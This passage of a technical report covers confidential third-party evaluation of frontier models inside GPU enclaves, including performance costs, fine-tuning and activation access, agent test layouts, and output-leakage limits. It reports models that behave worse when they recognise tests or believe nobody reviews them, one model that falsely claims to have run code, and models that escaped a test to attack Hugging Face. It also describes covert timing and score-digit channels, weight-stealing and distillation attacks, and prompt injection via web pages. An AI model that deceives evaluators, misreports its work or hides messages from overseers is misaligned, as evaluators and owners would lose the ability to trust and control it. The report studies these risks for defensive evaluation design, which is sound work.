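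Less careful software slowed down much more on the same chip. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that a naive PyTorch program ran 1.87 times slower on an H100, while a tuned system added only 1% to latency for models with more than 30 billion weights. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found an even larger slowdown when training on several GPUs. Each training step took between 3.3 and 42 times as long on four confidential GPUs, mainly because traffic between them had to be encrypted and authenticated. In the B200 benchmark, the loss for eight-GPU training with 16-bit numbers was 10 to 13%, so a party that wants to train the model further during a test no longer faces a prohibitive delay.

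Blackwell's main advance over Hopper is that it encrypts the data GPUs send each other over NVLink. Hopper's confidential mode isolates a group of GPUs but leaves that data readable. Anyone planning to run a secret model on eight Hopper H200s should consider this risk, particularly if the host keeps the machine on its own premises.

The encryption itself seems to add little delay. Verma and Drean measured an added delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, even though Hopper's links are unencrypted. They suspect the delay comes from a fixed set-up time in Nvidia's closed firmware.

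Unadapted software also suffers more on Blackwell, because faster arithmetic makes delays between chips a larger share of the total time. vLLM normally saves time by overlapping the end of one step with the start of the next. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, this overlap saved no time on an H200 and lost time on a B300. Changing one setting to turn it off recovered 57% of the lost throughput for a 27-billion-weight model.

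One limit on Blackwell affects trust more than speed. The host can assign an enclave a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs on a shared network of links. *The Serialized Bridge* points out that attestation does not yet cover the host program that creates these groups, or the routes it sets in the switches.

### A 744-billion-weight model on eight H200s

In an experiment, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used Tinfoil's platform to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200s. Tinfoil published the results in June 2026. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports an overhead of 6.7% for normal serving and 33.4% with interpretability hooks, which are small pieces of code that copy out the model's internal activity for study.

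The hooks are slow mainly because of how the model must run to accommodate them. A replayed CUDA graph never executes the hooks' Python code, so vLLM has to turn the recording off and launch every operation separately. Each launch then pays the confidential-mode toll. To separate the two effects, the experiment also ran the model step by step without hooks:

| Way of running | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Overhead | Overhead for GLM-5.1 |
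|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded graph | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 6.7% |
| Step by step, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | Not given |
| Step by step, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33.4% |

The timings in seconds must come from a second model, which the post does not name. They give an overhead of 11% (0.494 / 0.445 = 1.11), but the post lists 6.7% for GLM-5.1 beside them. The post's statement that GLM-5.1 had an overhead of "33-38%" therefore seems to combine the two models.

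Only the unnamed model has a result for running step by step without hooks, and running this way explains nearly all of that model's increase. The same is probably true of GLM-5.1, since Verma and Drean found that turning off graphs in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead on other models.

The timings also show a larger slowdown that the percentages don't show. Even in ordinary mode, running step by step with hooks took 3.5 times as long as running the recorded graph. The unnamed model was nearly five times slower with hooks inside an enclave than in normal serving outside one, and most of that difference had nothing to do with encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording most of the model and running only the layers with hooks step by step, which would help with both slowdowns.

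### Why an enclave without a GPU is too slow

The Attestable Audits prototype ran entirely on a CPU because Amazon's Nitro Enclaves had no confidential GPU. Schnabl and colleagues measured 1.84 tokens per second for Llama-3.1-8B in the enclave and 202 on an ordinary L40S GPU. At those speeds, generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 75 hours in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU.

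The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on the GPU. The paper's better-known figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor. The enclave caused little of the delay, since the same number of processor cores generated only 2.04 tokens per second without it. But it roughly doubled the cost of testing on a processor because it required renting a larger machine.

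Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, found a similar gap with Intel TDX. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated 3.44 tokens per second in a CPU-only enclave and 69 on a machine with an ordinary GPU. CPU-only enclaves are still useful for rehearsing a protocol with a small model, but a large model needs confidential GPUs.

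### A worked example with a trillion weights

Suppose two companies want to test a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each. The weights take up 1 TB of GPU memory, and the GPUs also need room for the cache, which holds intermediate results for every question in progress.

| Server | Total GPU memory | Left after 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s (80 GB each) | 0.64 TB | Does not fit |
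| Eight H200s (141 GB each) | 1.13 TB | 0.13 TB, very tight |
| Eight B200s (183 GB each) | 1.46 TB | 0.46 TB |
| Eight B300s (about 287 GB each) | 2.29 TB | 1.29 TB |

Serving software also takes some of this memory, so the real margin is smaller. The cloud company Vultr ran GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model, at 8 bits on eight B200s without an enclave. Each GPU held about 89 GiB of weights and had 64 GiB left for the cache, enough for 691,392 tokens. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.) Scaling the model up to a trillion weights would leave about 34 GiB on each GPU, enough for roughly 360,000 tokens if the larger model needs the same cache per token. Confidential mode reserves only another 0.7 GB on each B200, so one B200 server is still enough.

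**Loading.** Yin and Wang timed how long it took to load a 59 GiB model into one confidential B300. The standard method took 287 seconds, eight parallel threads took 57, and a loader designed for confidential mode took 8.4. At these rates, loading 1 TB would take about 75, 15 and just over 2 minutes, respectively. Eight GPUs loading their shares at once could be faster. The owner also has to send the encrypted weights to the machine, which takes at least 13 minutes for 1 TB over a 10-gigabit connection.

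**Running the test.** Suppose the test has 2,000 questions, each asked ten times, and answers average 1,000 tokens, so the model has to generate 20 million tokens. Assume the server generates 1,000 tokens per second in ordinary mode, including the time spent reading prompts. That is plausible for a model of this size, since Qwen3.5-397B generated 867 tokens per second on eight B200s with long prompts and short answers. Assume also that the whole server rents for $50 per hour.

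| | No enclave | 7% more time | 35% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 5.6 hours | 5.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Rental | $278 | $297 | $375 |

The enclave adds $19 in the first case and $97 in the second, both trivial compared with the cost of the staff who prepare the test. Using the standard loader would add about $63, more than three times the cost of the 7% overhead.

The 35% column leaves out the slowdown that hooks cause outside an enclave. If step-by-step execution made this model 3.5 times slower, as it did with the unnamed model, the full test would take about 26 hours and cost $1,320. The parties could reasonably use hooks on a sample of the questions and run the rest normally.

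If the token rate were half what was assumed and the price were double, the 7% run would take about 12 hours and cost just under $1,200. Speed and rental cost are therefore weak reasons to reject an enclave for a model that fits on one server.

### Models that need more than one server

At 8 bits per weight, eight B300s could hold a model with somewhat more than two trillion weights, with little room left for the cache. A model should be tested at the precision used to serve customers, so a trillion-weight model served at 16 bits would need 2 TB, the same as two trillion weights at 8 bits.

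Without enclaves, models are routinely spread over several servers. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 running on 24 B300s in three servers. Nvidia's confidential mode supports encrypted NVLink among up to eight GPUs, and none of the measurements above used more than one server. Trask and colleagues name larger confidential clusters as their next goal.

The obstacle is the network between servers. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards (GPUDirect RDMA). According to the B200 benchmark, confidential mode blocks this direct exchange. The data must instead go from the GPU through a bounce buffer to the processor, across the network to the other processor, and through a second bounce buffer to the other GPU. The benchmark does not measure the speed of that route, but a result from Yin and Wang on a single server suggests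 that it could be slow. With NVLink turned off, the GPUs fell back on ordinary network software and exchanged only about 10 MB per second.

How much this matters depends on where the parties divide the model. Tensor parallelism across two servers would send traffic over the slow route at every layer. If the parties instead put the first half of the layers on one server and the second half on the other, only one list of numbers per token would cross the network. With 8,192 two-byte numbers per list, a model writing 1,000 tokens per second would send about 16 MB per second, plus another 16 MB for every 1,000 tokens of prompt. One GPU's encrypted link to its processor can carry far more, roughly 10 GB per second, but the fallback that Yin and Wang measured cannot carry even 16 MB per second.

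A two-server evaluation therefore looks feasible on paper, but the parties should time a public model on the same two machines before committing to a schedule. A new standard, TDISP, may eventually remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly with an enclave. It requires hardware and driver support, which the B200 server did not yet have.

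## Fine-tuning, inspecting and testing agents inside the enclave

A fixed list of questions shows how a model responds to one way of asking. The model may do better with different wording, more attempts, tools or a little further training. Its developer may have trained it to refuse questions on a subject, or to forget the subject, without removing the knowledge completely. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. A low score therefore sets only a lower limit on what the model can do.

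### How much prompting misses

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured the gap on models where they knew what knowledge had been suppressed. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge and leave other abilities intact, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions per method and added one public model, for a total of 65, then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or the activations (the numbers a model computes internally). The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions for the best version from each of four methods.

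| Model | No attack | Best prompting attack | Best attack on weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning, or further training, restored most of the lost knowledge within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. A single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The last method in the table resisted fine-tuning best, but its models could barely hold a conversation.

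Of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompting attack on 64, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a cleverer prompt might achieve later. These results may not generalise far, because all 65 models came from one small original. The untouched model, in the first row of the table, also gained more from prompting than from tampering, so deeper access probably matters most when training has suppressed an ability.

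The amount of training a model needs is evidence of whether fine-tuning taught it something new or brought out an ability it already had. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sixteen steps seem too few to teach most of a subject. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap.

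Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this into a test for hidden behaviour. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. Five control models behaved well with or without that suggestion. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart using ten prompting attacks with 100 answers each. They then fine-tuned all ten models on open examples of the bad behaviour, but updated only a share of the trainable weights. When that share was 5%, every model with a hidden behaviour learned it faster than its control.

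To compare different behaviours, they divide the score after limited training by the score after training all the weights:

R = e(M_p) / e(M_1)

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code. Training 5% of the weights gave an R of 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that a large prompt search never found in the model. Training all the weights hides the difference, because any model then learns the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

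The evidence on changing activations is more mixed. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities and then tried to elicit them. Prompting and fine-tuning could work, but steering the activations failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a more targeted edit matches fine-tuning on eleven such models, using about as much compute as an ordinary run. However, an edit fitted to one way of hiding an ability did not work on another, so fine-tuning is still the safer default.

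A separate problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the passages where it reasoned that it might be in a test. Evaluators cannot do this through an ordinary API, which does not let them edit a model's reasoning.

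### Access levels for evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Suitable for | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
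| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as log-probabilities or activations | Substantial | Large jumps in ability | State of the art |
| AL3, white-box | All internals, including gradients, and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result | More innovative processes |

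*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also recommends that everyone adopt the same black-, grey- and white-box access tiers. For tests of deception, Apollo Research asks for a much higher minimum, consisting of the model's unedited reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, activations, and whatever else the developer's own testers used. Current access falls far short of this. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

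An enclave makes the higher levels easier to grant, because the evaluator's program can have white-box access while the evaluator's staff see only the agreed result. An owner might reasonably refuse AL3 to a rival's employees but grant it to a program whose code the owner has read.

### Repeated prompting

A skilled tester reads an answer, changes the prompt and tries again. If both sides had to review new code for each change, testing would take months. The parties can avoid this by approving one program that treats prompts only as data. The evaluator can then send new encrypted prompts as often as the agreement allows without changing the enclave's measurement.

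The program can also do the rewriting itself. One of the five prompting attacks that Che and colleagues used, PAIR, refines its prompts automatically. Inside an enclave, the procedure would be:

1. The evaluator loads a second model, the attacker, along with its goals and scoring code.
2. The attacker writes a prompt, and the tested model answers.
3. The scoring code grades the answer and passes the grade back to the attacker.
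4. The attacker rewrites the prompt, and the loop continues until it succeeds or uses up its budget.
5. The enclave releases the share of goals that the attacker achieved.

Nobody outside the enclave sees the prompts or answers, but the attacker also needs GPU memory. The approved program should also let the evaluator set the system prompt, draw many answers to the same question, and read or edit the model's reasoning. If the owner's inference code lacks these functions, the evaluator will find out only when adding them would require another review.

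Human testers are better at noticing the unexpected, but they need feedback between rounds. They can learn little from a success rate alone about why a prompt failed, while full transcripts reveal much more about the model. The parties could agree on something in between, such as a reason code for each failure and a few excerpts.

Exploration also conflicts with a public commitment to a fixed number of runs. To keep them separate, the parties can cap the tokens used for exploration, then freeze the prompts and register one final scored run. They should also plan for staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclave evaluations still require all parties to be online at once, which is easier to manage for an afternoon than for three weeks.

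### Fine-tuning and its memory needs

Fine-tuning shows the model examples, calculates for each weight the direction in which a small change would improve the answers (the gradient g), and adjusts the weights. The usual method, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight w. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

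where η sets the size of the step, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε prevents division by zero. In a common arrangement, the GPUs have to hold the following for each weight:

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight (16 bits) | 2 |
| Gradient (16 bits) | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight (32 bits) | 4 |
| Average m (32 bits) | 4 |
| Average v (32 bits) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

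A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 TB, which would fill seven servers of eight B300s each and leave almost no room for the activations that training also has to store. One such server, with 2.29 TB, could fully train a model of at most about 140 billion weights. Since Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts direct links among no more than eight GPUs, full training of a trillion-weight model inside an enclave is not practical for now. Training at this scale is demanding even outside an enclave. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe rebuilding parts of their company's system to fine-tune a model of nearly three trillion weights, which by the same arithmetic takes about 48 TB.

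Low-rank adapters (LoRA) need far less. They leave each weight matrix W frozen and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 8,192 × 8,192, it has 67 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, so together they have 262,144 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. The share depends on the rank and the shape of the matrices. Even at 1%, the adapters for a trillion-weight model would have 10 billion weights and need 160 GB for training. The frozen weights take up 1 TB when stored at 8 bits, which brings the total to 1.16 TB. That fits on eight B200s and leaves about 0.3 TB for activations.

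Adapters appear to be good enough for elicitation. Kane and colleagues used them for all their larger models, and two fine-tuning attacks, one of which used LoRA, together matched or beat prompting on 64 of 65 models. The main difficulty may be the number of training runs. In one experiment, Kane and colleagues compared two models at seven values of p with five random seeds, which took 70 short runs for each behaviour. The owner can approve the training program once, as with repeated prompting, and the examples stay secret.

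Some developers already sell fine-tuning through an API, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting such services for audits. But the model's owner would then receive the training examples, which show what the evaluator is looking for.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs an environment for the model to practise in, as well as examples. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss, before its release, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The model practised biology tasks with a web browser and hacking tasks in a coding environment, and it still did worse than o3. An outside evaluator who wanted to repeat this confidentially would have to put the whole practice environment inside enclaves.

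#### Who controls the altered weights

A fine-tuned model contains secrets from both sides, because it is a copy of the owner's model and may have memorised the evaluator's examples. Even the adapter alone is sensitive, because its dimensions reveal the width of the model's layers and its contents come from the evaluator's data. If the training removed refusals or brought out knowledge of weapons, the altered model is also more dangerous than the one on sale.

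Neither party should therefore receive the altered weights. The enclave should create them, use them only for the agreed tests and delete them after each one. Trask and colleagues explain that software in the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in the protected memory. When the enclave stops, saved versions of the altered model become unreadable, even if the host keeps the disk. This holds only if the approved software cannot export the weights or the keys.

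However, a power failure can destroy days of training. If the parties want to be able to resume, the enclave can save a copy encrypted with a key split into two halves, one for each side. A new enclave could open the copy only if both sides released their halves, and either side could make it permanently unreadable by destroying its half.

Nobody can inspect the altered model afterwards to settle a dispute, so the signed result should include hashes of the training program, the examples, the settings and the random seeds. The parties could then repeat the training in a new enclave, although small numerical differences between runs may prevent an exact match.

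### Inspecting the model's internals

Pour Demain, the think tank that ran GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, has published a design for this kind of test in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. It builds on *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), which argues for going beyond black-box testing. The evaluator uses a fixed set of functions, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which returns measurements of the model but never its weights. All output then passes through a controlled export process. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four functions.

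- Activation capture copies the list of numbers h that the model holds for a token at a chosen layer. The evaluator can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a pattern in h. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, in which internal signs of test recognition appeared at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in the model's written reasoning.
- Representation steering changes h while the model runs. The *Reference-Grafting* edit, for example, is h ↦ h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v. It removes whatever part of h lies along a direction v (a list of numbers of length one) and puts a reference value t\* in its place.
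- Expert-routing analysis applies to models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. It records which sub-networks the model uses for which subjects.
- Input gradients measure how strongly a small change to each part of the prompt would affect the output. They help an evaluator find the words that trigger a behaviour.

A fixed interface makes approval much easier, because the owner has to review four functions once instead of every new experiment. But evaluators can't use a technique that someone invents halfway through the test. The measurements also still pose a risk to the owner, because evaluators can learn a good deal about the weights from enough activations.

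The design includes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so an owner who rejects one may accept another. In practice, two rivals must choose who hosts the machines. If the owner hosts them, its weights never leave its premises, but the evaluator's secrets are in a rival's building. If the evaluator or a public institute on its side hosts them, the owner takes the risk instead, and it has more to lose. A neutral host, such as a commercial cloud, is easier for both to accept as long as neither suspects it of working with the other.

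#### What exists so far

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enclaves with confidential GPUs | In commercial use |
| Hooks that copy activations from a large model in an enclave | Run on GLM-5.1, about a third slower than the same setup without an enclave |
| Access control and governance | Demonstrated by Pour Demain |
| The standard interface with all four functions | Designed, but still in need of implementation and testing |

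The GLM-5.1 experiment used vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to its developers' post, *vLLM-Lens*, the tool so far works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. That works well for capturing activations and steering the model. Inspecting expert routing would require extra hooks. Computing input gradients would probably require a different program, since gradients need a backward pass and vLLM is built to run models forward.

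The tool completed a full evaluation of Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in about four and a half minutes on four servers. Repeating this in enclaves would be much harder because the connection between confidential servers is slow.

### Agents, tools and target machines

An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. To test whether a model can break into a company's network, the evaluator must provide one for it to attack. One enclave could hold everything, but separate enclaves keep the model away from the scoring code and let the parts that need no GPU run on cheaper machines.

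| Enclave | Contents | Whose secret | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights and inference code | Owner | Yes |
| Harness | Tasks, scoring code and logs | Evaluator | No |
| Tools | Command line, simulated websites and search engine | Mostly the evaluator | No |
| Targets | Machines with planted weaknesses | Evaluator | No |

*C8s* (2026), an architecture for running many connected programs in enclaves, gives each component credentials only after it passes attestation. Other components reject connections without those credentials, and all outgoing traffic is encrypted and goes only to verified destinations. The same approach would work here. A short public program could hold the list of approved measurements and check every enclave, so each party would need to verify only that program's report by hand.

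The model is supposed to break into the target machines, and once it has, it could switch off any network rules they enforce themselves and send test material to the host in readable form. Each target should therefore run in a sandbox inside its enclave, and the program that controls its network traffic should run outside that sandbox. This layout combines existing techniques, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation that uses it.

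#### Why the live internet has to stay out

A web search discloses the question to the search engine's operator, which in some cases is also the model's owner. Encrypting the connection hides its contents from the host but not from the website at the other end, which no attestation covers. A test question is only a few hundred bytes long, so the model, or hidden code in the owner's software, could easily hide one in an ordinary-looking web address. Web pages can also contain instructions that trick an agent into revealing what it is working on.

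A live connection would also make it easier for a model to break out of the test, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

The usual substitute is a large collection of web pages copied in advance, with a search engine running inside the enclave. This works reasonably well for research tasks, but the pages go out of date. The agent also can't open accounts, make purchases or deal with strangers who respond unpredictably, so tests of fraud or persuasion are much less realistic.

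An artificial setting may also make it easier for a model to recognise a test, though steering could partly compensate. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Evaluators can also estimate how the closed setting affects scores by running non-secret tasks twice, once in the enclave and once outside it with live access. If scores are much lower in the enclave, they should treat the secret result as a low estimate.

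### More freedom under rules agreed in advance

Both sides have to approve the code and the form of the output before the run, but the best evaluators often don't know what they are looking for until they see something odd. Giving an evaluator more freedom to explore means the model's owner knows less about what it is agreeing to.

The easiest way for evaluators to reduce this conflict is to do most of their exploring on an open-weight model of similar design, or on the mock models that Trask and colleagues describe, and bring only finished experiments to the enclave. They will still miss oddities that occur only in the real model.

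Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, propose a system that lets an analyst explore somebody else's confidential data while keeping the analysis secret too, which is close to an evaluator's position. It divides the enclave into an interactive controller and a verified runtime. The analyst types commands into the controller, which need not be trusted and holds only placeholders for the data. The runtime holds the data, carries out the commands and tracks which results derive from secrets. It returns a result only if the agreed policy allows it. Afterwards, a zero-knowledge proof shows the data's owner that every command complied with the policy, without revealing the commands.

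On AMD's confidential virtual machines, this added less than 5% to the time for fine-tuning a language model and less than 17% for data analysis. The approach looks promising for evaluations because the owner would approve a policy instead of each program, but someone still has to write that policy. For instance, a rule that permits averages of activations but no single values may be too strict for a tester investigating one strange answer. The same rule may be too loose if the tester can request thousands of overlapping averages.

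*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests two other ways to handle material that is too sensitive to share. A few of the evaluator's staff could view it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and pass on only a summary. Inside an enclave, such a system could read full transcripts and tell the evaluator why an attack failed. Both sides would have to trust the system's judgement, and the tested model might write text designed to mislead it, so the parties should first try it on transcripts they can both read. On-site viewing suits companies better than rival states because, like embedded assessments, it depends on an enforceable contract.

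## Limiting what leaves the enclave

Even a flawless enclave leaks information, because its output depends on the secrets inside. The parties therefore have to control everything that leaves the enclave, including logs, error messages and timing as well as scores. These can reveal information about the model to the evaluator, or about the test to the model's owner.

### Counting the bits

An output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. A score on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. A list of which questions the model passed can carry up to 1,000 bits.

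Activations are far larger. For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, stored at 16 bits, each token produces

60 × 8,192 × 16 ≈ 7.9 million bits

A million tokens' worth would fill about 1 TB, as much as a trillion model weights stored at 8 bits each. A secret test is much smaller. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token can be stored in 17 bits, so 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens take up 3.4 million bits, or 425 kilobytes.

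| Output or secret | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the whole test | 1 |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 |
| Exact score on 1,000 questions | 10 |
| Pass or fail on each question | 1,000 |
| A probe with 8,192 weights | 131,000 |
| The secret test | 3.4 million |
| Activations for one token | 7.9 million |
| 1 TB of model weights | 8 trillion |

The test can therefore leak through a much smaller channel than the weights would need. At one bit per second, leaking the whole test would take 39 days and leaking the weights about 250,000 years.

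These figures are upper limits. An honestly computed score reveals almost nothing about individual weights, but hidden scoring code could use the score to send a message, even if it calls only allowlisted functions. A cap on bits protects the weights well but does little to protect the architecture, because even a short message can reveal valuable details about it. Eight bits can encode a layer count of up to 256, and four more can pick the width from 16 plausible values. The last digits of four category scores carry 13 bits, so they could encode both facts while the scores still look ordinary.

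McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or serving code can be highly sensitive. The host can see how large the encrypted upload is, so the owner may reveal this size before the test starts. Padding the files to an agreed round size hides the true size but makes the upload take longer.

### What the evaluator can learn about the model

Log-probabilities can expose part of the weights themselves. To choose the next token, a model takes its final list of activations, h, which has d numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix W. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

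z = Wh

V is usually much larger than d. Once someone has collected more than d of these score lists, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives the model's width, and a standard decomposition of the same data gives W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used OpenAI's public API to extract the entire last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and to find the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. An evaluation that exported full log-probabilities would make the attack possible again. A thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce a million lists of log-probabilities, and slightly more than 8,192 lists are enough for the attack on a model with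 a width of 8,192.

The attack has not gone deeper than the last layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains why with a small artificial model. In one matrix of the layer below, the outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters undetermined. When Khilar added noise to the scores, the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still recovered the exact width when the noise was about as large as the scores. If this holds for real models, noise protects weights much better than architecture.

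Log-probabilities also reveal activations. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a full set of next-token probabilities determines the last layer's activations, h, up to a linear transformation. An owner who exports the full set has in effect exported those activations, even if they refuse to export activations directly.

Withholding the probabilities may not be enough if testers can use logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so when a bias is added to a hidden score, the rounding depends on how large that score was. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used this to recover the exact scores of two tokens in at most 52 queries, seeing only which token the model chose each time. They also extracted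 the output layer of a small model, again up to a change of coordinates. Subtracting the largest score before adding the bias removed the leak in their tests. An evaluation can usually leave out logit bias altogether.

The evaluator's program can still train a probe inside the enclave and release only the probe's accuracy. Exporting the probe itself would reveal the model's width, because a probe has one weight for each activation it takes as input.

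#### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can train its own model on another model's answers without access to the weights, which is called distillation. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a skill can be transferred through different kinds of output. The researchers gave a model with 0.6 billion weights extra training that raised its score on school mathematics problems from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to transfer that gain to the original model. Training on the scores of only the most likely tokens recovered 12% of the gain, training on the scores of all tokens recovered 56%, and training on the improved model's written answers recovered 96%.

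Written answers contain far fewer bits than full score lists, so bit counts are a poor guide to the risk of copying. The experiment probably overstates how easily a rival could copy a model, because the copy started from the same original model as the model it was trained to imitate.

Releasing summaries instead of transcripts seems to be weak protection. Commercial APIs often return only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had a weak model expand summaries and final answers into approximate reasoning, then trained another model on the result. After further training with reinforcement learning, that model improved about as much as one trained on the full reasoning. Their budget limited the experiments to models with up to 3 billion weights.

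The number of answers matters more. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes attackers replicating a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries that cost tens of dollars. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, recommend stating a copier's total queries and distinct prompts separately, along with what the interface accepts and returns. Their case study used 5,231 prompts. A test that collects ten answers to each of 2,000 questions would give the evaluator a useful training set of 20,000 answers if they all leave the enclave as text.

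### What the model's owner can learn about the test

The owner needs much less data to spoil a test, and ordinary record-keeping can supply it.

| Source | What it can reveal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal logs | Which questions a safety filter blocked, and why | Keep the logs inside and delete them |
| Error messages | Pieces of a prompt that the software could not process | Replace messages with a few fixed codes |
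| Running time | How much text the model wrote | Release the result at a fixed time |
| Message lengths | The length of each prompt and answer, despite encryption | Pad messages to one size |
| Billing records | Token counts and GPU hours | Rent a fixed block of time |
| Published scores | The subjects of the test, from category names | Use neutral names, or publish one total |

Timing, message lengths and billing are mainly visible to the host. The model owner learns them too if it cooperates with the host or is the same company, as in the Gemini pilot, where Google was both.

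A model generates tokens one at a time, so longer answers take longer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hides the difference by making the model generate the same number of tokens every time and discarding the surplus. If answers average 1,000 tokens and the limit is 4,000, the model generates four times as much text, and the $297 run in the earlier example would cost nearly $1,200.

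An evaluator can avoid most of that overhead if the enclave sends nothing until the run ends. The host then sees only the total running time, which reveals less than 15 bits for a seven-hour run timed to the second. Holding the result until an agreed hour hides the running time as well.

Agent tests are harder to protect because, when the model, harness and tools run in separate enclaves, the host can see the size and timing of every message between them. Hidden code in the owner's software could leak 20,000 bits, enough for about six of the secret prompts, by sending each of 20,000 messages either slightly early or slightly late. The enclaves should therefore exchange messages of one size at fixed intervals, and send dummy messages when they have no real ones. These measures do not hide activity on the memory bus and shared hardware, which a host with physical access can also watch.

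Hidden code might also store a question during one run and send it out during a later one. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by starting every session in a new enclave, with wiped memory and no permanent storage.

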